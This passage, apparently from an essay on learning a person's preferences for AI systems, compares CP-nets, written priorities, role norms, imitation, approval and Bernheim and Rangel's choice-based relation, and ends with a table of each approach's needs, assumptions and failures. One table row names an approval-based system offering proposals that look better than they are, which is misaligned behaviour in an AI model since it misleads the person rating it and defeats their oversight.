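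Someone who sides with Bernheim and Rangel can reply that "reads two lines" and "takes the first thing that is good enough" are choice rules. Several such rules will fit the diner's orders and imply different preferences, so the extra rankings come from the model and not from the choices. This reply is fair when the model is a guess, but much weaker when there is independent evidence for the model, for instance if the diner says they never read past the second line or someone has tracked their eyes. Without such evidence, it seems better to accept the few rankings the choices support and vary the order of items on the menu.

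### The approaches side by side

If a finished CP-net is correct, it can identify the best dinner on many new menus. Imitation and the relation defined by Bernheim and Rangel stay much closer to the choices people have made, and approval requires a person to rate proposals. Written priorities and role norms set out what a system should respect, but somebody still has to find out what the diner likes.

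| Approach | What it needs | What it assumes | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| CP-net from an interview | Answers about parents and table rows | The person knows their preferences, all else being equal, and reports them sincerely | A missing parent or variable |
| CP-net from comparisons | Answers about pairs of outcomes | A rule for errors, and usually a limit on parents | Systematic errors that the learner takes for preferences |
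| CP-net from observed choices | Choices, menus and beliefs | A choice rule | A false row because the menu or the rule was wrong |
| Written priorities | A second CP-net, two thresholds and the user's own network | The authors chose well, and distance reflects how serious a conflict is | A small distance that hides a serious breach |
| Role norms | Standards that the people affected have agreed on | Those people can take part and reach agreement | Norms that suit whoever was able to negotiate |
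| Imitation | Past choices and their menus | The person's behaviour is good enough to copy, and similar situations are recognisable | Copied mistakes |
| Approval | Ratings of proposed actions | The person can judge a proposal and rates it sincerely | Proposals that look better than they are |
| Bernheim and Rangel's relation | Choices from many menus under varied conditions | What a person consistently chooses is better for them | Few rankings, or a habit that passes for welfare |
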